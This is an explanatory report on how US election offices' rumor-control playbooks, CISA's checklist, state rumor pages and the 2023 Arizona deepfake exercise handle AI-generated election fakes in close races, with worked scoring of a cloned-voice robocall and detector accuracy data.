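# How election officials' rumor-control playbooks handle AI-generated content in close races

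## What election rumors are and who answers them

An election rumor is an unverified claim about how voting or counting works, or how it went in a particular place. The term covers true claims as well as false ones, because in the first hours often nobody outside the election office knows whether a claim is true. On election day in 2022, word spread that machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, were rejecting ballots. The rumor was true. Printers at dozens of voting sites had produced ballots too faint for the tabulators to read. This led to a false claim that those votes would never count. Voters could leave their ballots in a secure box, and staff counted them at the county's central facility.

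In the United States, state and local election offices answer most election rumors. Many keep a playbook, a written procedure for noticing, judging, answering and recording rumors. Some also run a rumor-control page, an official web page that corrects specific false claims. The best-known example came from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since 2023, officials have had to apply these procedures to AI-generated content, which is text, sound, images or video made or altered by generative AI. The stakes are highest in a close race. If the winner leads by a few hundred votes, a false message that keeps a few hundred people at home could change the result, and many people will be ready to believe a false story about the count.

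### Who runs American elections

No national body runs U.S. elections. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Constitution gives states the right to regulate elections, states have historically authorized local jurisdictions to run them, and federal requirements have come to set the framework. Each state has a chief election official, in most states the secretary of state. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) says that this official has an oversight or advisory role and that counties usually do the work, though in some states cities or townships do. States also vary in how much say they have over local offices, which can depend on how they select local officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration*.

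Counties typically run elections. NACo (2025), the national association of counties, reports that county governments have primary responsibility in 36 states, and that counties oversee more than 100,000 polling places and over 630,000 poll workers in each election cycle. Townships outnumber counties, though. *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2013) reports 10,072 election jurisdictions, of which 5,312 were townships in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin and another 1,620 were townships in four New England states. Two-thirds of all jurisdictions had fewer than 5,000 registered voters, and only 340 had more than 100,000. Those figures are old, but the Election Assistance Commission still puts the total above 10,000, with electorates that range from a few hundred people to over 5 million.

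The official who has to answer a rumor usually has a small office and another job. Ballotpedia's *Who runs elections in the United States?* notes that in many municipalities the person in charge is a clerk, recorder or registrar with duties besides elections. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, mentions in passing that many offices have no dedicated communications staff.

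The local election clerk is often the only person who can say whether a claim is true. Suppose a video appears to show someone feeding completed ballots into a shredder in a named county. Checking it would mean finding out what the county's envelopes look like this year, how many ballots the office mailed out and how many came back, who had a key to the storage room, and whether the county has a room like the one in the video. Most of the answers are in the local office's logs or known to its staff. State officials hold some of the relevant records, such as the statewide voter roll, and can explain state law to a much larger audience than a town clerk can reach, but they will usually still have to call the clerk.

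Federal agencies have a less direct role and do not count votes. The Election Assistance Commission gives election offices guidance and distributes federal grants. CISA has supported the security of those offices since 2018, though R Street observes that the agency has rolled back some of those duties under the current administration, which shifts the work to states and localities. The FBI and the intelligence agencies can investigate who made a fake (attribution).

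This spread of responsibility is a drawback when the false content is sophisticated and the office is small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the 2026 midterms. Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki presented research there that highlights a need for closer coordination between election administrators, AI companies and civil society, and for more money and expertise in election offices.

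### What an office can speak to

False content around an election comes in three main kinds, and an election office stands in a different position toward each.

False voting instructions mislead people about when, where, how or whether to vote. In 2016, for example, people posted images on social media telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes a robocall that used an AI-generated voice resembling President Joe Biden's to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting in the state's primary. Election offices set or publish the voting hours, places and rules, so they have full authority to contradict false instructions flatly and immediately.

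False evidence of fraud is a claim, often with a picture or video, that someone has corrupted the vote or the count. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots with some of the most common election falsehoods, including rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. An election office can answer such claims only as far as its own records go. A county can show that its machines passed their tests and that its totals match its paper ballots. It can't vouch for other counties or prove in an afternoon that no fraud took place anywhere, so sweeping claims are harder to answer than specific ones.

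Strictly, an invented candidate statement isn't an election rumor, because it makes no claim about voting or counting. PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, examined six AI-made ads about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, from a group called Citizens for Sanity. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." A Texas county clerk has no records that would show whether Talarico ever said anything like that. Even a clerk who knew would have good reason to stay quiet, because clerks also count the votes for his opponent and must look impartial.

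Campaigns and the press respond to these instead. PolitiFact did so with an article. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate in Wisconsin, sent her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a cease-and-desist letter over a series of AI ads about her. R Street supports leaving the response to others, arguing that the remedy should be truthful speech rather than government regulation.

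These kinds of rumor sometimes overlap. The New Hampshire call imitated a candidate's voice to give voters a false instruction. An election office can answer the part it knows by confirming that the primary is on Tuesday and that voting in it does not stop anyone from voting in November, without ruling on whether the voice is real. If a fake video showed a candidate quitting the race, the office could confirm that the name was still on the ballot. Answering a fake recording of an election official is clearly the office's responsibility, since the official can say whether the conversation took place.

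### Generated, edited, staged, miscaptioned

How a false item was made is separate from what it claims. AI is one method among several, and some of the most effective election fakes were made without it.

A deepfake is AI-generated audio, imagery or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz gives the example of an ad from the Maine governor's race in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back.

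Edited material is a real recording that someone has altered by ordinary means. In May 2019, a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spread on Facebook and made her seem to slur her words.

A staged video is a fake that people film with actors and props, with or without AI. In October 2024, one such video appeared to show a man tearing up mail ballots marked for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board could call it a fake because the envelopes in it were not the county's.

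Miscaptioned material is real and unaltered but has a false description. In September 2020, people shared photographs of mail-ballot envelopes in a California dumpster as proof that someone had thrown away that year's votes. Sonoma County replied that the envelopes were empty and came from the 2018 election.

Each county compared the item with its own records, so neither needed to know what software, if any, the culprits had used. This comparison matters more as AI-generated content gets harder to detect by eye. Chatbots are a poor substitute for the records. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. Even an accurate test for AI would not flag a miscaptioned photograph, because the photograph is real.

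### How much AI content there was in 2026

Before the 2024 election, many specialists expected AI tools to flood the public with deepfakes and made-up proof of cheating, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Tuquero concluded afterwards that AI had not defined that campaign. Two years later, AI-generated content was far more common, at least in paid political advertising, the only category that anyone counts carefully.

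In its 15 October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political ads, put the cycle's spending on AI ads at $137 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 220 ads across 34 states, with 81 percent from Republican advertisers and 12 percent from Democrats. Only 27 percent had a disclaimer about AI. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle.

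Most of the growth in spending on AI-generated ads came late. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 ads worth about $20 million in May and at least 164 worth just under $80 million by 4 September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). After the election, Deck cited a newer total of $187 million (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

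These numbers are large compared with 2024 but small compared with the rest of the campaign. According to the project's October release, the two sides together spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the AI ad spending it had found across all races over the entire cycle.

Project staff say their total is an undercount. They find AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for telltale visuals, so they miss uses that leave no visible trace. The list also includes ads that AI merely "enhanced", so an ad with a synthetic backdrop can count alongside the one Walker describes, an invented scene in which Governor Kathy Hochul of New York walks beside Mayor Zohran Mamdani and reminds him "don't say affordable".

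For a county clerk, the more important limit is that most of these are campaign ads, which election offices do not police. Federal law does not regulate them either, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and where a state has its own rules, courts or state-level bodies generally enforce them. The count mostly misses the content that clerks do handle, because the project looks at ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital venues. It leaves out a cloned voice on a robocall or a fake video of a poll worker that somebody posts for free. The rise from almost nothing to $137 million is therefore good evidence that the tools have become cheap and ordinary in politics, but weak evidence of how many false claims about voting people made with them.

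### The calendar of a close race

Election offices face different rumors at different stages of an election. Dates and rules vary so much that *Helping America Vote* (2025), a general guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, refers readers to state or local officials for local procedures. The stages below are in their usual order.

Voting starts weeks before election day. Federal law requires states to send ballots at least 45 days before the election to military and overseas voters who have requested them, which in 2026 meant by 19 September. Most states then open some form of early or mail voting to everyone. False instructions spread during this period, such as wrong dates, claims that open polling sites are closed, and invented identification rules. Fakes about destroyed ballots also begin now, because ballots are in the mail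 and in drop boxes, where people can imagine something happening to them. The election office still has time to correct false claims, since a voter who hears a wrong date in October can still hear the right one.

Officials lose that slack on election day. Rumors then concern long lines, broken machines, threats at polling places, and small physical details that seem suspicious. In 2020, voters in Arizona believed that the felt-tip pens at their polling places would spoil their ballots. The pens did not spoil ballots, and Maricopa County had chosen them because the ink dries fast. Some election-day rumors are partly true, as those about faintly printed ballots were in 2022, so an office that automatically denies every rumor will sometimes be wrong.

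After the polls close, election offices publish unofficial totals in batches, and the lead can change hands as they add mail ballots. Early on 4 November 2020, Milwaukee reported about 170,000 absentee ballots at once, which put Biden ahead in Wisconsin. Some people called this a fraudulent "dump", although the city had said beforehand that it would report the ballots that way.

The canvass, the official check of all returns, comes next. Local officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in, decide which provisional ballots to accept (these come from voters whose eligibility the office still had to confirm), and fix mistakes in the election-night figures. Such mistakes are normal. In Antrim County, Michigan, in 2020, an error by the clerk's office briefly showed Biden ahead in a heavily Republican county. The office corrected it within a day or so, and the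 correction led to a national story about rigged machines. In a close race, every such correction attracts lawyers and news coverage.

False instructions can also return during the canvass. Some states let voters fix problems with a mail ballot after election day, such as a signature that does not match the one on file, and campaigns in tight races contact those voters individually. Even days after the polls close, a text message with the wrong deadline could keep some of these ballots from being counted.

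Certification is the formal declaration of the result, first by local boards and then by the state. Rumors at this stage tend to allege that officials are hiding what the canvass found, or that a board may refuse to sign if it has doubts. A forged memo, or a recording in a clerk's cloned voice "admitting" to changed totals, would do the most damage here because it would reach board members as well as the public just before the board voted.

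A recount may follow, automatically or at a candidate's request, depending on the state and the margin. Some states recount before certifying the results and others after. Totals almost always shift a little because people or machines read a few ambiguous marks differently and a stray ballot turns up in a machine's tray. Each change can prompt a claim that somebody "found" votes, which the clerk can answer only with the paperwork for that tray.

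## How a rumor-control playbook decides what to answer

A clerk who answered every rumor on that schedule would have no time left to run the election, and some of the answers would make matters worse. A playbook therefore has to help the office choose which rumors to answer. One written method grew out of CISA's work on the 2020 election, and several states have borrowed parts of it.

### The page CISA built in 2020

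CISA opened its Rumor Control page two weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It offered the page to voters as a place to sort rumors from facts about election security (CISA, 2020). Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, told a Senate committee that he wanted the facts to reach people before misleading claims took root (*Examining Irregularities in the 2020 Election*, 2020). This is prebunking, which gives people the facts about a likely false claim before they encounter it rather than afterward, as debunking does.

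Soon after the page opened, emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, threatened Democratic voters with consequences if they did not vote for Donald Trump. CISA did not need to know who had sent the emails to post a useful entry on ballot secrecy. The threat was empty because nobody could find out how a person had voted. More emails came the next day, with a video that seemed to show someone hacking voter registration records and obtaining federal write-in ballots, a backup for military and overseas voters. CISA added two entries, one on how senders fake an email address and one on the safeguards around those ballots. U.S. officials traced the emails to Iran within 27 hours, according to StateScoop's *No evidence SolarWinds hack touched election systems, acting CISA chief says*.

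After the election, CISA used its Rumor Control page to explain why hackers could not have secretly flipped the vote. Trump was claiming that fraud had beaten him, and on 17 November he fired Krebs, the agency's director. In February 2021 Brandon Wales, the acting director, told a conference of secretaries of state that some of CISA's decisions on disinformation had been "controversial" and that it wanted to "get back to basics", by which he meant cyber and physical security, according to The Hill's *Federal cyber agency reevaluating its role in countering election disinformation*. He also wanted to keep the support of both parties in Congress. But that spring a bipartisan group of 11 state election chiefs thanked CISA for Rumor Control and asked for more help against foreign disinformation, according to StateScoop's *Secretaries of state ask DHS to expand anti-disinformation fight*.

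CISA kept the page and released a revamped version in October 2022 under the name "Rumor vs. Reality", with separate parts for rumors before, on and after election day, as Friedman reported in *CISA underscores election efforts ahead of November* (2022). The 2024 version of CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality* carried a notice near the top that it was "not intended to address jurisdiction-specific claims." A voter could learn there that staff store the ballots a scanner can't read and count them later, but not what had gone wrong with the scanner at her own polling place. Answering a fake about a named county was therefore always the county's job, even before CISA retreated from election security. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage that expected the agency to be "largely absent" on election day in 2026.

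### Four questions before any answer

CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide*, written by a joint working group of election officials and industry representatives, explains how local offices can build rumor-control pages. It is undated, but it refers to X as Twitter, which suggests that it was finished before the summer of 2023. The guide advises offices to open a page only on subjects where they hold the facts, and to consult a lawyer first because the guide does not give them legal authority to run one. Each rumor must then pass four questions before an office answers it.

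Officials consider whether a claim is theirs to answer. If it concerns the inside of a voting machine, for example, the manufacturer may know more than the county, and the two could respond together.

The group wanted offices to check social media platforms and the news, as the law allows, to see how far a claim has spread. If few people have seen it, the office should consider whether answering would spread it further.

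The office considers whether it is sure of its answer. When a story is breaking, it may have only some of the facts. The group advised publishing with a warning that updates will follow, and naming any outside experts the office relied on. Maricopa County faced this situation in 2022, when it could promise a central count of its faint ballots while it was still finding out what had gone wrong.

If a rumor concerns a matter in litigation, the office's attorney should review the answer before the office publishes it. In a close race, this comes up most often after the polls close, when the campaigns may be suing over the same ballots that the rumors are about. The review might take an hour or a day, but the group set no time limit for this step or any other, which is an odd gap in a procedure for dealing with rumors.

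If a rumor included leaked information, called for violence or threatened imminent physical harm, the group sent it to local law enforcement instead of addressing it on the page.

### The amplification problem

Of the four questions, the one about spread most often leads offices to stay quiet. Suppose that 300 people in a neighborhood Facebook group have read that staff left a ballot drop box unlocked overnight, and that the election office has 40,000 followers. If the office posts a denial, it introduces the rumor to tens of thousands of people who had never heard it. Most of them will believe the denial, but some will skim it and remember only the drop box. If one follower in a hundred comes away suspicious, that makes 400 people, more than had seen the original rumor. A local reporter may then write about the controversy that the denial created.

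But if officials don't respond, the 300 people get no answer. If the rumor then spreads widely overnight, a reporter looking for the facts the next morning will find nothing official to cite. According to the working group, the main benefits of a rumor page include giving other people something accurate to quote and turning up in searches.

For public posts, it makes sense to decide whether to answer a claim by how far it has spread. When a claim has already reached most of the people an office could reach, a denial introduces it to hardly anyone, but when it has reached only a few hundred, a denial may do more harm than good. The group didn't estimate how often denials plant the claims they deny, which is a question for experiments. But their reasoning assumes that the office can see how far a claim has spread and that a claim does most of its damage by spreading, and neither is true of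 a phone call.

### Fourteen boxes to tick

The last page of CISA's guide is a checklist of 14 yes-or-no statements in four groups. "Assessment" covers whether the office is the right body to respond, and "Trends" covers how visible the rumor is. "Amplification" covers who else is reporting the rumor, whether it comes with dubious media, and whether there are corrections the office could pass on. "Consequences" covers what the rumor could lead to.

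If the office answers yes to a majority of the questions, meaning at least eight, it "should discuss moving forward with dispelling the rumor." After that discussion, it may still decide not to respond. The group wrote that there is no firm threshold, that the right response always depends on context, and that offices should add their own criteria.

Every item on the list counts the same, so "trending on social media" adds as many points as a message that tells people what to do. Several of the "Trends" items also tend to be true together. A trending rumor is usually on more than one platform, and reporters usually notice it, so a single burst of attention can add three points. No item covers the risk that a voter might miss the chance to vote.

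Only one of the 14 items deals with unverified or misrepresented pictures, video or audio. A blurry screenshot and a perfect copy of the clerk's voice count the same on that item, so a convincing deepfake can add at most one point to a rumor's score.

### Writing the entry, and keeping a record

The group recommended that an office that has decided to answer a rumor open its entry with a true statement, give the rumor in one sentence, and then explain at length in plain language, with links to independent sources. The fact comes first because an entry that opens with the rumor may spread it or confuse people.

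The guide's sample entry is about impersonation. Its "Rumor" line is that an account claiming an identity must belong to that person or organization, and its "Reality" line is that malicious actors can use fake personas and impersonate real accounts. The explanation suggests looking for a verification checkmark and checking whether the account is brand new. The checkmark advice became less reliable when Twitter began selling its blue checkmarks in 2022. Such advice needs regular updates, which a small office may not manage to make.

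Journalists often use the reverse order, giving the claim before the facts. *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026), an Associated Press fact check that Salina Post ran the day before the midterms, starts with the claim that touchscreen machines in several states were flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. It then reports that election officials blamed user error or an easily fixed screen calibration problem in almost all cases and said there were no more complaints than in past years. Each order has its reasons, because fact-checkers write mainly for people who have already seen the claim, while many of an election office's followers have not.

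The group also wanted a written record of each decision. The office notes why it addressed the rumor or left it alone, what might have happened if the rumor had spread, and whether the moment was right to step in. In a close race, the notes on unanswered rumors may be the most useful to a clerk, because a losing campaign may ask why the office corrected one side's rumor in an hour and ignored the other's. The clerk can answer that question better with notes made at the time than from memory.

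### Scoring a cloned voice

Suppose that at six o'clock on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, 4,000 voters in one county get a recorded phone call in a cloned version of the county clerk's voice. The message says that their precincts will vote on Wednesday instead because of equipment trouble. Three voters leave worried messages at the election office, and one sends in the recording from his voicemail. The clerk plays it at eight that evening and knows at once that she never said it.

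By noon on Monday, a local television station has run the story, and people are sharing the recording on Facebook and X. The table applies the checklist at both times and shortens the wording of its items. The scoring is this report's own because the working group published no scored examples.

| Item | Sunday, 8 p.m. | Monday, noon | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | | | |
| Office can tell the claim from good-faith debate | Yes | Yes | Nobody honestly disputes the date |
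| Office has the expertise and responsibility to correct it | Yes | Yes | The office runs the polling places |
| Topic is disputed, and the facts are changing or little known | No | No | The date is fixed and well known |
| Claim concerns the office's own systems, information or processes | Yes | Yes | It is about the county's own voting day |
| **Trends** | | | |
| Trending on social media | No | Yes | On Sunday it exists only on phones |
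| Spreading on multiple platforms | No | Yes | Facebook and X by Monday |
| Traditional media are reporting it | No | Yes | Local television |
| Several rumors are merging into one | No | No | The call stands alone |
| **Amplification** | | | |
| Several organizations in the sector report similar items | No | No | Only this county's voters got the call |
| Comes with unverified or misrepresented pictures, video or audio | Yes | Yes | The cloned voice |
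| Office could amplify corrections by platforms or the media | No | Yes | The television report is a correction |
| **Consequences** | | | |
| Includes a call to arms or other directions for action | Yes | Yes | "Vote on Wednesday" |
| Centers on a coming event where early fact-checking could help | Yes | Yes | Election day |
| Could cause physical or reputational damage | Yes | Yes | Voters may blame the clerk |
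| **Yes answers** | **7 of 14** | **11 of 14** | |

Seven is exactly half, so the call falls one short of a majority on Sunday evening. It passes easily on Monday, although neither the call nor the list of people who received it has changed. The only difference is that the office has lost 16 of the 35 hours it had before the polls opened at seven on Tuesday.

The exact scores depend on judgment. If the false message had been about a polling place that had supposedly moved, the third item might get a yes, because most people don't know their polling place by heart, and the Sunday score would be eight. If the voice had been a stranger's, someone might answer no on reputational damage, and the score would be six. But the result does not depend much on these choices. Six of the 14 items can hardly get a yes until a rumor becomes public: the four under "Trends", the one about reports from other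 organizations, and the one about corrections to pass on. A private call therefore needs a yes on all eight of the others to reach a bare majority. A rumor that everyone is talking about, like the one about touchscreens, could get a yes on all six and need only two more.

Low spread roughly means low harm for rumors of fraud, but not for calls that give the wrong election date. A story about shredded ballots that 4,000 people have heard is a small problem unless they repeat it. A call with the wrong date can do harm without being repeated, because the caller has already picked the audience and reached it. If one in 20 of 4,000 people called stays home on Tuesday and finds the polls closed on Wednesday, the call has prevented 200 votes. The checklist recommends action most strongly once a claim is in the news, but news coverage on Monday might reduce the damage, because other people have begun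 to correct the claim.

The reason for holding back is also weakest here. An office can announce that every precinct votes on Tuesday, from seven in the morning, without mentioning the call, so voters who never got it learn nothing harmful. The office may also be able to phone or text voters in the affected precincts, who are roughly the people who need the correction.

The working group wrote the checklist to decide what goes on a web page, which it called only one part of a response. A sensible clerk would ignore the score and start making phone calls, but offices write procedures for times when that clerk is away and a deputy has to follow them. The group invites additional criteria, so an office could add a rule that overrides the score and requires an immediate answer to any message that gives voters a wrong date, place or method of voting, however few people seem to have heard it. The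 New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 went out two days before a primary, so the timing in this example is plausible.

### What state and county offices do instead

Few state offices describe their rules for choosing which rumors to answer as fully as the working group did, and many have no dedicated rumor page. Most entries in the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) list of official election information pages are plain "Frequently Asked Questions" pages.

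Washington State stays close to the federal model. Each entry on the Washington Secretary of State's *Rumor Has It…* gives the reality, then the rumor, then the facts, and the office describes its subject as "trending rumors found on social media". One entry addresses the belief that election workers throw out ballots to influence results. According to the entry, workers can only challenge a ballot, for example over a missing signature, and a three-member county board decides, with at least two votes needed. This explanation is useful to publish before a tight count. But because the office chooses rumors that are trending on social media, the Sunday phone call would not qualify for an entry.

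New Mexico launched its rumor page a week before its 2022 primary to correct the "most prevalent" misinformation, according to New Mexico Secretary of State's *Rumor vs. Reality Website Fact Checks Misinformation About New Mexico's Voting* (2022). The page borrowed CISA's title and still quotes CISA's old page, but it uses questions and answers instead of putting the reality first. By July 2026, New Mexico Secretary of State's *Rumor vs. Reality* included entries on whether a president can cancel an election and whether troops can stand at polling places. One of the best entries explains that the numbers on the state's results site before election day are test data, which staff clear before the count. No federal page could have explained that, and an image of those numbers would be very useful to someone making a fake.

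The same page has a long entry on the SAVE Act, a bill in Congress that would require proof of citizenship to register. The office calls it "an administrative disaster waiting to happen". That is an argument about policy, even if the office is right, and the first item on the federal checklist is meant to separate rumors from good-faith disagreement. The entry gives voters who support the bill a reason to distrust the rest of the page, including anything the office may need to post there during a recount. Advice on recognizing AI fakes appears separately, under the New Mexico Secretary of State's *Voting & Elections*, where one tip is to listen for extra background noise.

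The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Rumor Control* page avoids amplifying rumors by leaving most of them out. Most headings begin with the word "TRUTH" and give only the fact, for example that the state does not allow voting machines to connect to the internet. This suits claims that come back every election cycle but is less help with new ones, and the office last updated the page in November 2021. One entry describes how viral accusations of voter suppression in 2020 led thousands of hostile callers to jam election offices' phone lines. Voters would use the same lines to report a strange call or ask whether it was true.

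North Carolina answers some rumors on a schedule. Its "Mythbuster Monday" posts, collected in the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Listen to Reality, Not Rumors*, went out on Mondays in 2023 and 2024 whether or not a rumor was spreading, and they often repeated earlier answers. In October 2023 and again in August 2024, they addressed the claim that a poll worker's writing on a ballot invalidates it. Repetition is reasonable if the rumors repeat too, and Brouard and Harper note in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that rumors often follow the same pattern every cycle. For new rumors, the state made a promise closer to the federal one, to answer promptly when it learned of "widespread" misinformation. In *Mis- and Disinformation*, the board also invited the public to email anything confusing or sensational and promised to research it. An office that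 relies on watching social media will miss a private phone call unless a recipient reports it.

County offices that reply to people directly use looser rules. Los Angeles County has five people watching online conversations, and they step in "when we think it can make a difference", a spokesman says in *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (Tat, 2026). In June 2026 they answered a post on X that claimed the county had rejected the ballots of tens of thousands of people who voted for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor. Their reply began "This is incorrect/deceptive" and then said the county had challenged more than 9,700 ballots over mismatched signatures and nearly 3,000 with no signature, and had told every one of those voters how to fix the problem. Putting the verdict before the facts went against the federal advice. But a reply under the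 post mostly reaches people who have already seen the claim, so it is much less likely to spread the claim than an announcement to the whole county.

Orange County Registrar Bob Page told Tat that his staff answer questions but don't reply to people who are simply expressing an opinion, which keeps the small office out of arguments. It is less clear what they should do about confident false statements, which are neither questions nor opinions and are the form most election rumors take.

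## How offices check suspect recordings and prepare for fakes

The clerk in the Sunday phone call example could easily check the recording because the voice was supposed to be hers and she knew she had never said those words. Officials seldom have that advantage. A deputy may get a voicemail from a state official she has met twice, or a reporter may ask about a video of a warehouse in the next county. Since late 2023, election offices and the groups that advise them have added guidance for such cases to their playbooks. Much of it is older security practice, such as calling people back and protecting passwords, that offices now have a new reason to follow because of AI fakes.

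### The Arizona exercise

On 15 and 16 December 2023, the office of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, ran an exercise in Mesa on how AI could disrupt an election. His office worked with the Brennan Center, the Elections Group, which advises election offices, and the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit that made the deepfakes for the exercise. Scripps News reported that more than 150 election workers attended. According to the guide that grew out of the event, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), 14 of the state's 15 counties took part, along with police, IT staff and federal agencies.

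In a tabletop exercise, teams work through a simulated emergency. Most participants were in ten teams of eight to ten people. Each team ran an invented county on a budget too small for all the protections on offer, and its purchases affected what happened next. A team that bought anti-phishing training never faced the phishing attack, but might have had no money left for backup phones.

The organizers sent emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office, to trick county staff into giving up their logins. They played voicemails in cloned voices of the secretary of state's staff, telling counties to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. They also used photos that appeared to show an election official committing a crime, and calls from invented voters who said their ballots had not arrived. All the tools were free or cheap and needed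 no special skill.

Before the first scenario, a deepfake video of Fontes welcomed participants and wished them luck, and none of them learned it was fake until the end, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). A second deepfake closed the event, with Fontes saying he would watch his son play ice hockey on the frozen lake behind his house in Phoenix. Participants recognized this one as fake because Phoenix has no frozen lakes.

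Harris and colleagues don't report how many teams obeyed a false instruction, so the exercise is poor evidence of how often officials fall for fakes. They do describe participants becoming more cautious. Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, summed up her state of mind by the second day as "Trust no one." By then, many participants were asking callers for credentials and confirming messages in group chats they had set up with the state office and the police.

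Some officials changed their own routines. Constance Hargrove, the elections director in Pima County, told her staff to walk to her office if they got an odd email from her and ask whether she had sent it. Lewis began cropping her photos to show only part of her face. That may make her face harder to copy, but it doesn't protect the voice of an official who speaks at public meetings.

The Arizona secretary of state's office added AI-generated items to its later training for counties and set up an advisory committee, according to *Arizona SOS Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (2025). The committee recommended more training for officials, incident response plans, and a place to test AI tools, which became a clinic at Arizona State University. In May 2024 the office also ran a shorter exercise for journalists. *In role-playing elections officials for a day,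 journalists grapple with AI trickery* (2024) describes how MacDonald-Evoy's team got a voicemail from a state official asking for a username and password. The team thought the voice sounded off and phoned the official to check.

### Checking the event

The ice hockey video failed because of what it claimed, and an office can test many fakes the same way. It can check whether a ballot design exists or whether there is a precinct with a given number. A court order has a judge, a court and a case number, so the county attorney can usually find out within minutes whether it is real, regardless of the voicemail's sound quality.

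The check is always necessary because judges do sometimes extend voting hours on election day, and poll workers who ignore a real order turn away eligible voters. If they obey a false order, they take ballots after the legal closing time, and in a race with a margin of a few hundred votes, the campaigns' lawyers will fight over each of those ballots.

Small claims can be harder to check than dramatic ones. *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), by the AI education group CivAI with Arizona State University and the Elections Group, includes an AI-made post that seems to come from a real Virginia news outlet and tells voters they will have to pay for parking at the polls. Local reporters might not cover such a change even if it were true, so a lack of coverage is weak evidence that the post is false. The election office may not know either, because the parking lot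 probably belongs to a school or a church. Someone has to phone the owner, which is quick only if the office has the number.

This kind of check requires a specific claim. A video of unnamed people handling ballots in an unnamed room gives officials nothing to look up, and a recorded private conversation may be about something that left no records.

### Checking the speaker

When a suspicious call comes into the office, the simplest test is to hang up and call the person back. Staff need to use a number from the office's own list, because callers can fake the number that appears on the screen (caller ID spoofing). Harris and colleagues suggest a dedicated line that staff and polling place captains can call to confirm unusual or urgent requests. They also suggest code words, shared in person and changed from time to time, and confirmation through a second channel, such as a text message to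 back up a phone call.

Another tip from 2024 was to ask someone on a video call to raise a hand, because fakes tended to move stiffly. Relying on that is risky now because video models are improving, but better models don't make a code word easier to guess.

Callbacks fail if nobody can get through. In one of the guide's scenarios, AI-generated callers flood an office's phones with plausible questions, so the guide advises keeping internal numbers separate from public ones and printing the contact list. Callbacks also depend on temporary poll workers feeling free to question an order from a senior official, which is why Hargrove's instruction to her staff was useful.

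A stolen login defeats most of these checks because the false message comes from the real account. In June 2025, hackers got into the Arizona secretary of state's online portal for candidates and replaced candidates' photos with images of Ayatollah Khomeini, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026), submitted to a House committee. A voter who checked the official site would have found the fake there. The phishing scenario in the Arizona exercise therefore belongs in rumor playbooks as well as cybersecurity manuals.

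None of this helps much with a clip on Facebook, where there is no caller to call back. The office can only ask the person in the clip whether it is real, and that person may have good reason to say it isn't.

### Checking the file

An office can also examine the file itself. Some cameras and AI tools attach provenance data, a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and some AI companies hide a watermark in what their models produce. Finding either may settle the question, but the office learns almost nothing if both are missing, because these schemes depend on voluntary adoption, as Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100*. Voicemails normally carry no provenance data.

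Detection software instead analyzes the sound or picture to estimate whether AI made it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos about politics, mostly fakes, that had circulated on social media since 2018. The table compares some of their results for commercial tools in September 2025 with a crude rule that calls every item fake. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

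| Tool | Material | Correct verdicts | Fakes passed as real | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 93.5% | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 89.2% | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | Images | 83.6% | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Call everything fake | Images | 86.2% | 0% | 32 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Video | 75.1% | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | Video | 44.5% | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |
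| Call everything fake | Video | 81.5% | 0% | 32 of 32 |

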